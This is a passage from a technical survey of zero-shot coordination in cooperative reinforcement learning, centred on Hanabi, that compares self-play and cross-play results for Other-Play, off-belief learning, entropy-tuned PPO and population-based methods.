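| ACHA 1 | 22.84 | 0.01 | 2.03 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 1.32 |
| ACHA 3 | 0.01 | 21.67 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ACHA 4 | 2.03 | 0.08 | 21.72 | 3.43 | 0.04 | 1.84 |
| ACHA 5 | 1.42 | 0.18 | 3.43 | 21.24 | 0.02 | 2.03 |
| ACHA 8 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 20.70 | 0.00 |
| Rainbow | 1.32 | 0.01 | 1.84 | 2.03 | 0.00 | 20.52 |

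The eleven agents averaged 21.4 points in self-play and 1.0 in cross-play. Scoring a lost game as zero widens the gap. Bard and colleagues note that this rule matters little in self-play, where agents don't misread each other's clues, but a great deal when agents play with partners they did not train with. Even allowing for the rule, the cross-play pairs must have been losing nearly all their games.

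In the four-player version, ten ACHA agents averaged about 19 points when each played with copies of itself. Replacing one of the four copies with a different ACHA agent cut the average to 1.6 points, and the best combination reached 7.3.

Learned agents did no better with hand-written partners. When Bard and colleagues paired ACHA agents with SmartBot, SmartBot crashed because the agents made moves that its programmers had assumed nobody would make. Simple fixes stopped the crashes, but the team scored zero.

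Stronger self-play has not fixed this. The independent PPO agents that averaged over 24 points in the previous section had these scores in Forkel and colleagues' tests:

| Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

A likely reason for the collapse in larger teams is that every player comes from a different run. A five-player team has ten pairs of players who did not train together, compared with one in a two-player team, and a misunderstanding within any pair can lose a life. The two-player figure is uncertain because it comes from only four runs. *Expected Return Symmetries* reports an average cross-play score of only 4.02 for five two-player agents trained with the same algorithm.

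### What the agents had learned to mean

Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that a drop in score shows that the agents had conventions but not what those conventions were. To identify the conventions, Bard and colleagues counted how often an agent took each action immediately after each of its partner's actions.

The two ACHA agents mentioned earlier responded very differently to colour clues. Whatever colour its partner named, agent X's most common response was to discard its fourth card, which it did 37% to 45% of the time. Agent Y almost always played a card, and the colour determined which one. It played its fifth card after red, its second after yellow or blue, and its fourth after green or white, in at least 94% of cases.

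Suppose X names green to mark Y's fourth card as safe to discard, but Y takes the hint as a signal to play it. Cards that are safe to discard often can't be played successfully, so the team probably loses a life. Then Y names green to get X to play their fourth card, and X may well discard it. A few exchanges like this can lose the team all three lives.

X and Y use colours to send different kinds of message, but two agents can clash even if they use colours for the same purpose. Suppose we swap red and green throughout Y's code, so that green now means "play your fifth card". A team that uses the new code scores exactly as many points as before. Self-play therefore gives a learner no reason to prefer either version, and small random differences early in training determine which one it learns. Once one version begins to work, both players have a reason to keep it.

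### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn its reward, and otherwise they earn nothing. The levers have no labels that both players know, so the players cannot both settle on, say, "number one".

If all ten levers are worth 1 point, the strangers can only guess, so they match one time in ten and average 0.1 points. Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9. An agent training in self-play will settle on one of the other nine, since it can earn 1 point every time with its own copy. Two agents trained separately this way have a one in nine chance of choosing the same lever, so they average about 0.11 points together.

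Strangers would do far better to pull the 0.9 lever. Because it is the only lever that differs from the rest, both can identify it without prior agreement and earn 0.9 every time. Reducing the value of one lever doesn't lower the score of a team that trains together, since it can still earn 1 point every time, but it makes the best expected score for strangers nine times higher.

This plan works only if the partner reasons in the same way. A partner trained by self-play never pulls the 0.9 lever, so an agent that does would earn nothing. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to separate the two tasks defined above. An agent should pick at random among the nine better levers when preparing for many self-play partners, but pull the 0.9 lever when preparing for zero-shot coordination.

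### Relabelling the colours

Hanabi's colours, like the nine equal levers, can be swapped throughout without changing the game, because each colour has the same ten cards and the same stack to build. The ranks can't be swapped, because players have to play them in order and the deck has more 1s than 5s.

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rearrange five colours, counting the one that leaves them alone. Each is a symmetry, a relabelling φ of the states, actions and observations that preserves the rules and the rewards. Applied to a policy π, it gives a new policy φ(π), defined by

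φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ).

The relabelled policy φ(π) acts in the relabelled situation as π does in the original. For example, if φ swaps red and green, and π plays its fifth card after a red clue, then φ(π) plays its fifth card after a green clue. The five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, so every policy has 120 versions with the same self-play score, though some may be identical. Y's colour code treats yellow and blue alike, and green and white alike, so only 30 of its versions are distinct.

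Suppose Y is paired with a randomly chosen version of itself. The chance that they agree on the whole code is 1 in 30. Red means the same to both players one time in five, and each of the other colours two times in five, so on average they agree on only 36% of the colours. They will misread nearly two-thirds of their colour clues and will soon lose the game.

### Other-Play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues' remedy is to prepare an agent for this meeting during training. Self-play looks for the policy that maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play looks for

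π* = arg max E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where the average runs over all the symmetries φ, each equally likely. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so relabelling one at random has the same effect as relabelling each independently. An agent's Other-Play score is therefore the average result of all possible meetings between its own relabelled versions.

Training needs only a small change. Before each game, the software randomly relabels the colours for each player separately, so one player may see as blue what the other sees as red. The relabelling lasts for the whole game and applies to the cards, stacks, discards and clues, so every clue stays true.

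Y's code fails under Other-Play training because the two players may have different labels for the colours. If one player names red to get the fifth card played, the partner may see the clue as blue and play the second card instead. Other-Play rules out any convention that depends on which particular colour a player names, but a colour clue can still mean that the card fits its stack, since both players can check the stack under their own labels. In the lever game, Other-Play rules out a fixed choice among the nine equal levers, and Hu and colleagues' agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever, both in training and with strangers.

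"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination tests Other-Play in Hanabi by adding it to SAD, which lets agents see each other's intended moves during training. The paper compares SAD with and without Other-Play, then repeats the comparison with SAD's auxiliary task of predicting hidden information about the cards. Each of these four methods was used to train 12 two-player agents, with three seeds for each of four network designs. Every pairing played 10,000 games.

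| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play raised SAD's cross-play average by almost 13 points and lowered its self-play average by only 0.04, so the agents had gained almost nothing from giving the colours private meanings. In a small test, Other-Play also improved the agents' scores when they played with people.

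But the auxiliary task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, even though it doesn't involve relabelling. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on the literal meaning of clues and on confident predictions. If so, many of SAD's failures came from conventions that were obscure in other ways, and incompatible colour codes were only one of several causes.

Network design also mattered. With Other-Play and no auxiliary task, agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while those with more complicated networks developed different strategies and did worse together. The table mixes four designs, which makes it a harder test than inter-seed cross-play.

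Agents from independent designers would differ in more than their networks. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter for agents trained with Other-Play in Yokai, another cooperative game. They wrote 22 implementations that differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule and initial weights, and trained eight agents with each. Half the implementations produced agents that played too poorly to be useful. Among the other eleven, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This supports using different seeds as an easier substitute for separate designers, but the test covered only one method in Yokai, not Hanabi.

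### Where Other-Play stops working

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. Anyone who knows Hanabi's rules can supply it, but for a less clearly structured problem someone has to find the symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues note that this is as hard in general as deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels, a problem with no known fast method.

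Even a complete list of a game's symmetries does not guarantee that Other-Play will succeed. Hu and colleagues argued that Other-Play is the best method designers can agree on if they share no labels. Their proof assumed that Other-Play has only one best solution, but Treutlein and colleagues found a small game in which it has two.

In this game, two players choose between two levers, twice. They gain 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. Nothing distinguishes the levers or the players, so in the first round they can only guess. If they fail to match, they have to guess again. If they do match, they have something to build on, and there are two equally good ways to use it:

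- both repeat their choice;
- both switch to the other lever.

If both players repeat their first choice, or both switch, they win the second round whenever the first succeeded, and average half a point per game. But if one repeats and the other switches, they always fail the second round after a successful first, and lose half a point on average. Relabelling the levers doesn't change whether a player repeats or switches, so Other-Play never pairs a repeater with a switcher in training and never penalises the mismatch. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate runs did learn incompatible rules.

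Similar cases occur in Hanabi. The worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play used any colour clue to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is as arbitrary as Y's code, but rearranging the colours does not change it. The best of those agents tended to use colour clues to protect cards, which rearranging the colours does not change either. Agents with these two conventions will misunderstand each other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play may come from this flaw in the method rather than from imperfect training. The strategies that appeared in the more complicated networks fit that explanation, but nobody has shown how much of the gap it accounts for.

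Treutlein and colleagues also propose a fix called tie-breaking. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them with a function that all the designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that this is optimal if designers can share a method but no labels, and it nearly closed the gap in their small games. They still consider it unsatisfactory because the shared function is a randomly generated neural network. Designers must agree on the same random numbers beforehand, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid such arbitrary agreements. They would rather let designers share general ideas but no code, parameters or seeds, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

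Sometimes agents fail to coordinate because no option stands out. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) uses a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five equivalent cards. Other-Play stops them from always choosing green but gives them no other way to pick the same card. The paper lets each agent see where its partner is looking, so that the two can settle on a card during the game, but Hanabi's rules don't allow this kind of signal.

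### Learning the symmetries

*Expected Return Symmetries* introduces a method that does not need a list of the game's symmetries. It looks for transformations that turn one excellent policy into another, whether or not they preserve the rules of the game. Suppose two players can earn a point by both choosing 0, which scores immediately, or by both choosing 1, which scores one step later. Swapping the two actions is not a symmetry of the rules, because it changes when the point is scored, but it turns a team that always chooses 0 into an equally successful team that always chooses 1. Agents trained separately could easily disagree about which action to choose, so training should prepare them for partners who choose the other one.

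For two-player Hanabi, each agent learned its own set of transformations in four steps:

1. It trained six policies in ordinary self-play and froze them.
2. It drew 64 random exchanges of two actions, such as naming red and naming 3s. For each exchange, it trained a network to alter the observations so that the frozen policies would still score well with those actions swapped.
3. It kept the 11 transformations that best preserved the score.
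4. It trained five new policies with Other-Play, using these transformations in place of the colour symmetries, and entered the one that scored best.

The second step also rewarded transformations that could be combined and undone, as true symmetries can. Five agents went through the whole process independently and then played together. They were compared with five agents trained with independent PPO and five trained with independent PPO and Other-Play, using all 120 colour symmetries.

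| Training | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| With Other-Play, 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| With Other-Play, 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

Cross-play scores were 13 points higher with the learned symmetries than with the colour symmetries, even though nobody had given the agents any information about colours. The original aim was only to do without a list of symmetries. With every colour symmetry supplied, cross-play still fell 15 points short of self-play, so most of these agents' misunderstandings must have had other causes. The learned symmetries evidently cover many of those causes. The exact figures are rough because each group had only five agents, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

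In Hanabi, the improvement came with a 0.3-point drop in self-play score. The drop was much larger in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, where the same approach raised the average cross-play score from 6.7 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from 162 to 28. Results also depend heavily on which policies an agent learns its symmetries from. And because the method considers only one-to-one exchanges of actions and observations, it cannot turn a repeater into a switcher, so it also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds.

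## How can separately trained agents be made compatible?

Two agents won't misread each other if training leads them to the same policy. Other-Play removes some of the arbitrary choices that lead them to different ones. Off-belief learning goes further by settling in advance how agents interpret each other's actions. More recently, researchers found an ordinary training algorithm can do about as well if it keeps the agents' behaviour random enough while they learn. These approaches are designed for partners that learned by the same method. Other researchers train agents to work with a wider range of partners, but those agents have scored lower so far.

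### The Cat and Dog game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, illustrate the problem with a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob has to guess which it is, but a barrier blocks his view. Alice has three kinds of move:

- switch a light bulb on or leave it off, which is free and which Bob can see;
- remove the barrier, which costs the team 5 points and lets Bob see the pet;
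- end the game at once for 1 point.

If Alice doesn't end the game, Bob can guess, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. He can also end the game himself for half a point.

A team that trains together should use the light, since an agreed code earns 10 points every time. But "on" can mean cat or dog, and both codes work equally well. Hu and colleagues trained ten teams in self-play, and about half learned each code. An Alice from one team paired with a Bob from another scored 10 if their codes matched and −10 if they didn't.

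Removing the barrier earns 10 − 5 = 5 points with any partner who understands the rules. If the codes match with probability p, using the light averages 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points, which is more than 5 only if p is above three-quarters. For strangers p is one-half, so they should remove the barrier. However, when Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tried the game on language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, most of the models used an arbitrary signal.

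Hu and colleagues call a policy grounded if it relies only on what the rules guarantee, not on guesses about what a partner's actions imply. Other-Play would also lead Alice to remove the barrier, because swapping cat and dog is a symmetry of the game. Off-belief learning leads her to the same choice without needing a list of symmetries.

### Off-belief learning

In self-play, Alice's use of the light and Bob's interpretation of it depend on each other. Off-belief learning removes this circularity. An agent interprets past actions as if the players had been following a fixed reference policy, π₀. It then chooses its next action assuming that everyone will follow π₁, the policy it is learning, from then on.

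Let τⁱ be everything player i has seen and done, and let τ be a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. B₀(τ | τⁱ) is the probability of τ, given τⁱ, if everyone had been following π₀. The value of the player's position is then

V(τⁱ) = Σ B₀(τ | τⁱ) × V₁(τ),

where V₁(τ) is the average number of points still to come if everyone follows π₁ from τ onwards. The value of an action a is

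Q(a | τⁱ) = Σ B₀(τ | τⁱ) × [R(τ, a) + V₁(τ′)],

where R is the immediate reward and τ′ is the history after the action. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q(a | τⁱ) / T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | τⁱ) / T).

The sum in the last formula runs over all available actions. The temperature T controls how random the policy is. When T is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action.

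The usual starting point is a reference policy that acts at random. In the belief update formula given earlier, a player weights each possible history by the probability that the teammate would have taken the observed action in it. A random teammate is equally likely to take that action whatever the cards are, so the weights cancel out. The player therefore learns nothing from the action beyond what the rules guarantee. If the teammate names red, the marked cards are red and the others are not. In the earlier example, where Player 1 heard that their fourth card was red, the chance that it is playable stays at 3 in 8.

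In Cat and Dog, a random Alice would switch on the light equally often for cats and dogs. Bob therefore learns nothing from it, and ending the game for half a point is better than a guess that averages zero. Alice plans for a Bob who reasons this way:

| Alice's move | Bob's response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| uses the light | ends the game | 0.5 |
| ends the game | none | 1 |
| removes the barrier | sees the pet and names it | −5 + 10 = 5 |

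Alice gives up some reward to inform Bob because she expects him to make good use of what he sees. Grounded Hanabi players give clues for the same reason, even though they interpret clues only literally.

Hu and colleagues prove that π₁ is unique for a given π₀ and a temperature above zero. The beliefs B₀ don't depend on the policy being learned, so the agent can work backwards from the end of the game. The last player's choice depends only on B₀, the choice before it depends on B₀ and the last choice, and so on. Actions with the same value get the same probability, so ties aren't broken arbitrarily. This method, dynamic programming, doesn't apply directly to ordinary team training.

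The proof requires players to take turns, as they do in Hanabi. In a game with a single simultaneous move, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either of two equally good choices. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players move one at a time, with each move hidden until all of them have moved.

A unique policy does not always work well with strangers, as the game with ten levers shows. In off-belief learning, the second player assumes that the first chose at random, so it does best to pick one of the nine levers worth 1 point, with no reason to prefer any of them. The first player expects this and also picks one of the nine. They do no better than agents trained separately in self-play, whereas agents trained with Other-Play choose the lever worth 0.9. Off-belief learning stops players from relying on arbitrary conventions, but it does not make them look for an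 option that stands out.

### From random play to shared conventions

Hanabi has far too many histories for the exact calculation. In principle, an agent could learn by playing randomly up to some turn and then switching to the new policy, but random players almost never reach the positions that good players reach. Hu and colleagues therefore train in two stages. A network first learns from games played with the reference policy to predict a player's own hand. Then, on each turn of the main training, the software does the following:

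1. It draws a possible hand from this network and substitutes it for the player's real one.
2. It carries out the player's chosen action in the imagined position and lets the partner respond with the current policy.
3. It uses the imagined result to update the value of the action, while the real game continues with the real cards.

Hu and colleagues note that giving ordinary learning agents the grounded beliefs as an extra input would not be enough, because they would still develop conventions and the beliefs would lose their meaning.

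With a random π₀, the result is level 1. Using level 1 as the new reference policy produces level 2, and so on. A level-2 player interprets a clue as coming from a level-1 player, who chooses clues for the useful facts they convey. If level-1 players named red only for a 1 or a 2, the chance in the earlier example would rise from 3 in 8 to 3 in 4. Players can also learn from what a teammate doesn't do, because a teammate who passes up an action that looks good probably knows something that makes it worse.

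Each level therefore adds one step of inference to the same starting point, and in theory every run adds the same conventions in the same order. Hu and colleagues also prove that moving up a level can reduce the self-play score by at most t × T/e, where t is the maximum number of turns in a game, T is the temperature and e is about 2.718. For Hanabi, with a maximum of 89 turns and a temperature of 0.01, that is about a third of a point.

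"Off-Belief Learning" compares five training runs at each level of its method with Other-Play agents that use the same network design, all in two-player Hanabi. It also tests each method with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that uses rank clues to get cards played. Color Bot earned extra reward for colour clues early in its training, and Clone Bot learned to imitate people's games.

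| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| k-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
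| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level-1 agents take clues literally and read nothing into their partner's choices, yet a pair of them can average almost 21 points, about four fewer than the best two-player agents. Van den Bergh's three-player teams also took clues literally but averaged only 13.1, so much of their shortfall probably came from crude play rather than from literal clues. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of another 28%, but Hu and colleagues found on inspection that these cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

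Higher levels did not improve play with every partner. Between levels 2 and 4, the score with Color Bot rose by three points while the score with Rank Bot fell by 1.5. The agents were apparently moving towards a particular set of conventions that used colour clues more. Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot cannot be compared fairly, because Hu and colleagues picked Rank Bot from their five Other-Play runs.

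Separately trained agents also agree less in practice than the theory predicts. In Cat and Dog, separate runs started to diverge at the higher levels. Hu and colleagues attribute this to situations that rarely come up in training, where errors grow with each new level. After level 1, for instance, Bob hardly ever meets an Alice who uses the light. In Hanabi, however, the gap between self-play and cross-play was only 0.34 points at level 4. With three players, level 4 averaged 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play.

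k-level reasoning, the other method in the table, also starts from a random policy and builds up in levels. But each level learns the best response to a partner who plays one level lower, both in the past and in the future. A level-1 Alice therefore expects Bob to respond at random. If he picks each of his three options equally often, removing the barrier averages −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8 points, so she ends the game. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents at higher levels went straight from ending the game to using arbitrary light signals, without ever learning to remove the barrier.

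The same assumption slows learning even in turn-based games where everyone sees everything. In these games, k-level reasoning may need as many levels as there are turns to find the best play, whereas off-belief learning finds it at level 1.

### Agreement from a single setting

Off-belief learning requires a new belief network and another round of training for every level. Forkel and colleagues got slightly better agreement in two-player Hanabi from independent PPO by changing one number, the entropy coefficient α. It controls the size of the entropy bonus. The entropy of an agent's choice is

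−Σ π(a | τⁱ) ln π(a | τⁱ),

which is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and largest if all actions are equally likely. PPO adjusts the policy to increase the score plus α times this quantity. After training, the agent drops the randomness and always takes its most probable action.

This is an unexpected remedy, because random actions blur signals and an entropy bonus can make it harder for agents to start communicating. Forkel and colleagues explain why it can also make runs agree:

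1. If α is enormous, the bonus outweighs the score. Training then always ends with completely random behaviour, wherever it started.
2. As α comes down, the end point moves away from random behaviour, but it remains the only one as long as α stays above some threshold.
3. Suppose someone swaps red and green throughout the final policy. The rules treat the colours alike, so the swapped policy must be an end point too. There is only one, so the two policies must be identical.

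The final policy therefore can't contain a code in which red and green mean different things, and the same reasoning applies to every other symmetry of the game. Unlike Other-Play, this method doesn't require anyone to list the symmetries.

The proof covers an idealised form of training that stores a separate probability for every action in every history and follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. PPO instead uses a neural network and noisy estimates of that direction. An earlier version of the paper also claimed to prove the result for noisy estimates and ordinary step sizes. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that proof, withdrew it and now present the result as a conjecture.

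The type of bonus also matters. PPO rewards randomness in the current choice, but some other methods also reward an agent for reaching situations where it can act randomly later. Forkel and colleagues describe a game where two players score 2 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second. Matching also gives them an extra round with ten choices that don't affect the score. Agents rewarded for future randomness earn more of the bonus by reaching that round, so a larger bonus gives them more incentive to settle on one of the two arbitrary options.

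Even when all the runs agree, they may agree on a poor policy. Forkel and colleagues use a version of Cat and Dog in which removing the barrier costs 3 points and Bob gets 1 point for ending the game. With α between 8.1 and 8.5, agents learned to remove the barrier and scored 7. When the barrier cost 8, the agents ended the game for 1 point, although removing the barrier would have earned 2. The bonus makes Bob guess at random some of the time during training. Alice gains from removing the 3-point barrier if his guesses average more than 4 points, but the 8-point barrier requires an average above 9 out of a possible 10.

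Another of their examples resembles the lever game. Two players score 3 if they both choose A or both choose B, 2 if they both choose C, and nothing otherwise. With a high α, they learn to favour A and B equally, so after training they match half the time and average 1.5 points. The bonus prevents the players from settling arbitrarily on A or B, but it doesn't lead them to C, which would avoid that choice and always score 2.

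The method also failed in Yokai, the cooperative game in which Wolski and colleagues tested Other-Play. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

Hanabi was a much better case. Forkel and colleagues first tried a range of α values with two players and chose 0.05. They then trained new agents so that a lucky set of runs would not inflate the result. For each team size from two to four players, they used α = 0.05 and four runs. For five players, they used α = 0.08 and five runs. The public-private LSTM in the table is the network design used for off-belief learning.

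| Players | α | Standard LSTM: self-play | Standard LSTM: cross-play | Public-private LSTM: self-play | Public-private LSTM: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.49 | 24.46 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

The independent PPO agents in the previous section used α = 0.01. With the standard network, higher values raised their cross-play scores from 15.45 to 24.45 with two players and from 0.32 to 21.27 with five. Self-play scores fell by only 0.03 points with two players and 0.77 with five. Ordinary PPO agents therefore failed to cooperate across runs largely because of how they were tuned, and researchers who tuned PPO only for self-play had no reason to notice.

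Forkel and colleagues also trained their own version of off-belief learning, which averaged 24.30 in two-player cross-play at level 6 and 24.47 in three-player cross-play at level 4. PPO scored slightly higher with two players, but with three it scored higher only with the public-private network. PPO's clearer advantage is in computing time. On one L40S graphics processor, a PPO run with the standard network took more than 40, 60, 80 and 100 hours for two, three, four and five players. An off-belief learning run took more than 240 hours with either two or three players, roughly six and four times as long, respectively.

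Agents trained with different values of α also cooperated almost perfectly in two-player Hanabi if both values were high enough and fairly close together. Agents without memory needed a much higher α to become compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that these agents must fit their messages into the last observation, which pushes them towards very specialised conventions.

### Preparing for partners who learned differently

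Training every agent to reach the same policy helps only if the partner's designer does the same. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods in two-player Hanabi, pairing agents first with agents from other runs of the same method and then with 40 agents trained through four kinds of self-play.

| Method | With its own other runs | With 40 self-play agents |
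|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning had the best score in one column and the worst in the other. Hui and colleagues conclude that it lacks genuine zero-shot coordination ability. That seems too strong, since the task as defined earlier assumes that both agents have prepared for unfamiliar partners, and self-play agents have not. The result does show that off-belief learning can do poorly at ad hoc teamwork, where the partner may be any agent.

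The choice of partners may also have put off-belief learning at a disadvantage. In Hu and colleagues' tests, self-play agents trained with SAD averaged 7.29 points with Rank Bot and only 0.18 with Color Bot, whereas the higher levels of off-belief learning worked better with Color Bot. Two of the four methods used to train the 40 partners were versions of SAD. If those partners also relied mainly on rank clues, off-belief agents would have been especially poor teammates for them.

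The last three methods in the table train an agent with a varied population of partners. Storing and training a separate network for each partner takes a lot of memory and computation. ScaPT, Hui and colleagues' method, instead uses one shared network with a small separate output module for each partner, and rewards the modules for acting differently in the same situation. Without this reward, the modules all learned to act alike, and the main agent did worse with partners it hadn't trained with. TrajeDi and MEP encourage variety in other ways.

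ScaPT scored 0.3 points higher than MEP when paired with the 40 self-play agents, but each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test doesn't show which is better. All 40 agents learned through variants of Q-learning, as did ScaPT's own population, so they may have resembled its training partners more than a hand-written program or a person would.

In five-player Hanabi, enlarging ScaPT's population from two partners to five raised its score with unfamiliar self-play agents from 6.18 to 11.35. With eight partners it scored 11.39, and with fifteen it scored 9.10. Even the best of these scores is less than half the maximum, so adding partners was not enough to prepare the agent to play well with unfamiliar ones.

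Adversarial training uses difficult partners instead of varied ones. In chess, an agent improves by facing opponents that try to exploit its weaknesses, but in a team game, a partner that tries to lower the score can sabotage the team. A Hanabi partner could play unplayable cards until all three lives were gone, and the agent would learn nothing useful.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, rule out sabotage by requiring the difficult partner to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best response to at least one possible teammate. The partner trains only with an extra agent, called a manipulator, and tries to score as high as it can. The manipulator plays in ways that teach the partner habits that will cause trouble for the agent under test. After training, the manipulator is no longer needed.

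In the cooking game Overcooked, this method found a weakness in an agent that scored 240 in self-play. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other. A partner that had learned a reasonable anticlockwise policy kept getting in its way, and the score fell to 4.6.

Lauffer and colleagues tested Hanabi only with two players and reduced decks, one with three colours and three ranks and the other with four colours and four ranks. Self-play agents from different runs agreed much more often when trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.05 than with 0.01. Lauffer and colleagues suggested that this might be because the game was smaller or because their agents had no memory. Forkel and colleagues found the same effect with the full deck, and their agents without memory needed more entropy to agree, which makes both explanations less likely.

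Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, limit the difficult partner in another way. Leaving out an entropy bonus, agent i looks for the policy πⁱ that maximises

min over p of [J(πⁱ, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, π⁻ⁱ)].

Here π⁻ⁱ is the policy of the agent's actual partner, and p is the policy of an imagined adversary that takes the partner's place. KL measures how much p differs from π⁻ⁱ and is zero if they are the same. The adversary tries to lower the score but is penalized for behaving unlike the real partner. A larger τ lets it depart further from the partner's behavior. The agent therefore learns to handle plausible mistakes and changes of habit rather than sabotage. Training takes about twice as long as with ordinary PPO.

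Much of Qu and colleagues' argument concerns free-riding, where an agent leaves work to its partner. They prove that enough risk aversion reduces free-riding in certain games where players bear private costs. Hanabi players have only a shared score, so the case for using the method there depends on robustness to a partner's unexpected actions.

In two- and four-player Hanabi with a reduced deck of three colours and three ranks, the risk-averse agents lost less than ordinary PPO agents when they played with partners from other runs. But both kinds of agent had an entropy coefficient of 0.001, a tenth of the setting that had produced poor cross-play in Forkel and colleagues' full-deck tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether risk aversion would still help PPO agents trained with a high coefficient.

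Qu and colleagues also argue that entropy is not a general solution, because tuning it did not produce reliable cooperation in their versions of Overcooked and Tag, a chasing game. But Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play in Overcooked could keep improving up to an α of 0.50. The two Overcooked tests are not equivalent, because Qu and colleagues penalize each cook individually for moving. This gives the cooks partly conflicting interests, while the proof about entropy assumes a single shared reward.

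### What inter-seed cross-play can show

Most of these results come from running one program several times with different random seeds. If agreement between runs depends on details of the shared code, inter-seed cross-play will overestimate how well independently built agents cooperate.

Wolski and colleagues' Yokai experiment, described in the previous section, was a test of this. Besides the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, they varied other details that a written description of Other-Play might leave open:

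- the type of network and the number of hidden layers;
- whether they limited the size of updates to the network and to its score predictions;
- how many batches they divided the training data into;
- the discount factor, and a related setting that determines how PPO estimates the advantage of an action.

The researchers dropped every implementation that averaged below 5 points in self-play, which removed all those without memory. Pairing the remaining agents with partners from a different implementation lowered their average score by only 0.04 points. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.61 to 5.17 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.75 to 4.94 with partners from a different one. These intervals are too wide to rule out a loss of a few tenths of a point, but they do rule out a collapse like the ones seen in Hanabi.

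This is reassuring for Other-Play, but one team made all the changes, starting from the same base algorithm. Designers working separately might also represent the game differently or misunderstand part of the method. High-entropy PPO may be more sensitive to such differences. Agreeing to "use PPO with a high entropy bonus" would be too vague, because Forkel and colleagues' agents cooperated reliably only if their entropy coefficients were both high and close together, and the coefficient they needed depended on the network.

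The usual way of calculating these scores also makes them look more certain than they are. With four runs, researchers can form six different pairs, but each agent appears in three of them, so one unusual agent affects half the results. Forkel and colleagues point out that the standard error is then wrong, although they use the usual calculation in their Hanabi table to allow comparison with earlier work. Wolski and colleagues used each agent in only one pairing per implementation. In one implementation, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker, which a test with fewer runs could easily have missed or exaggerated.

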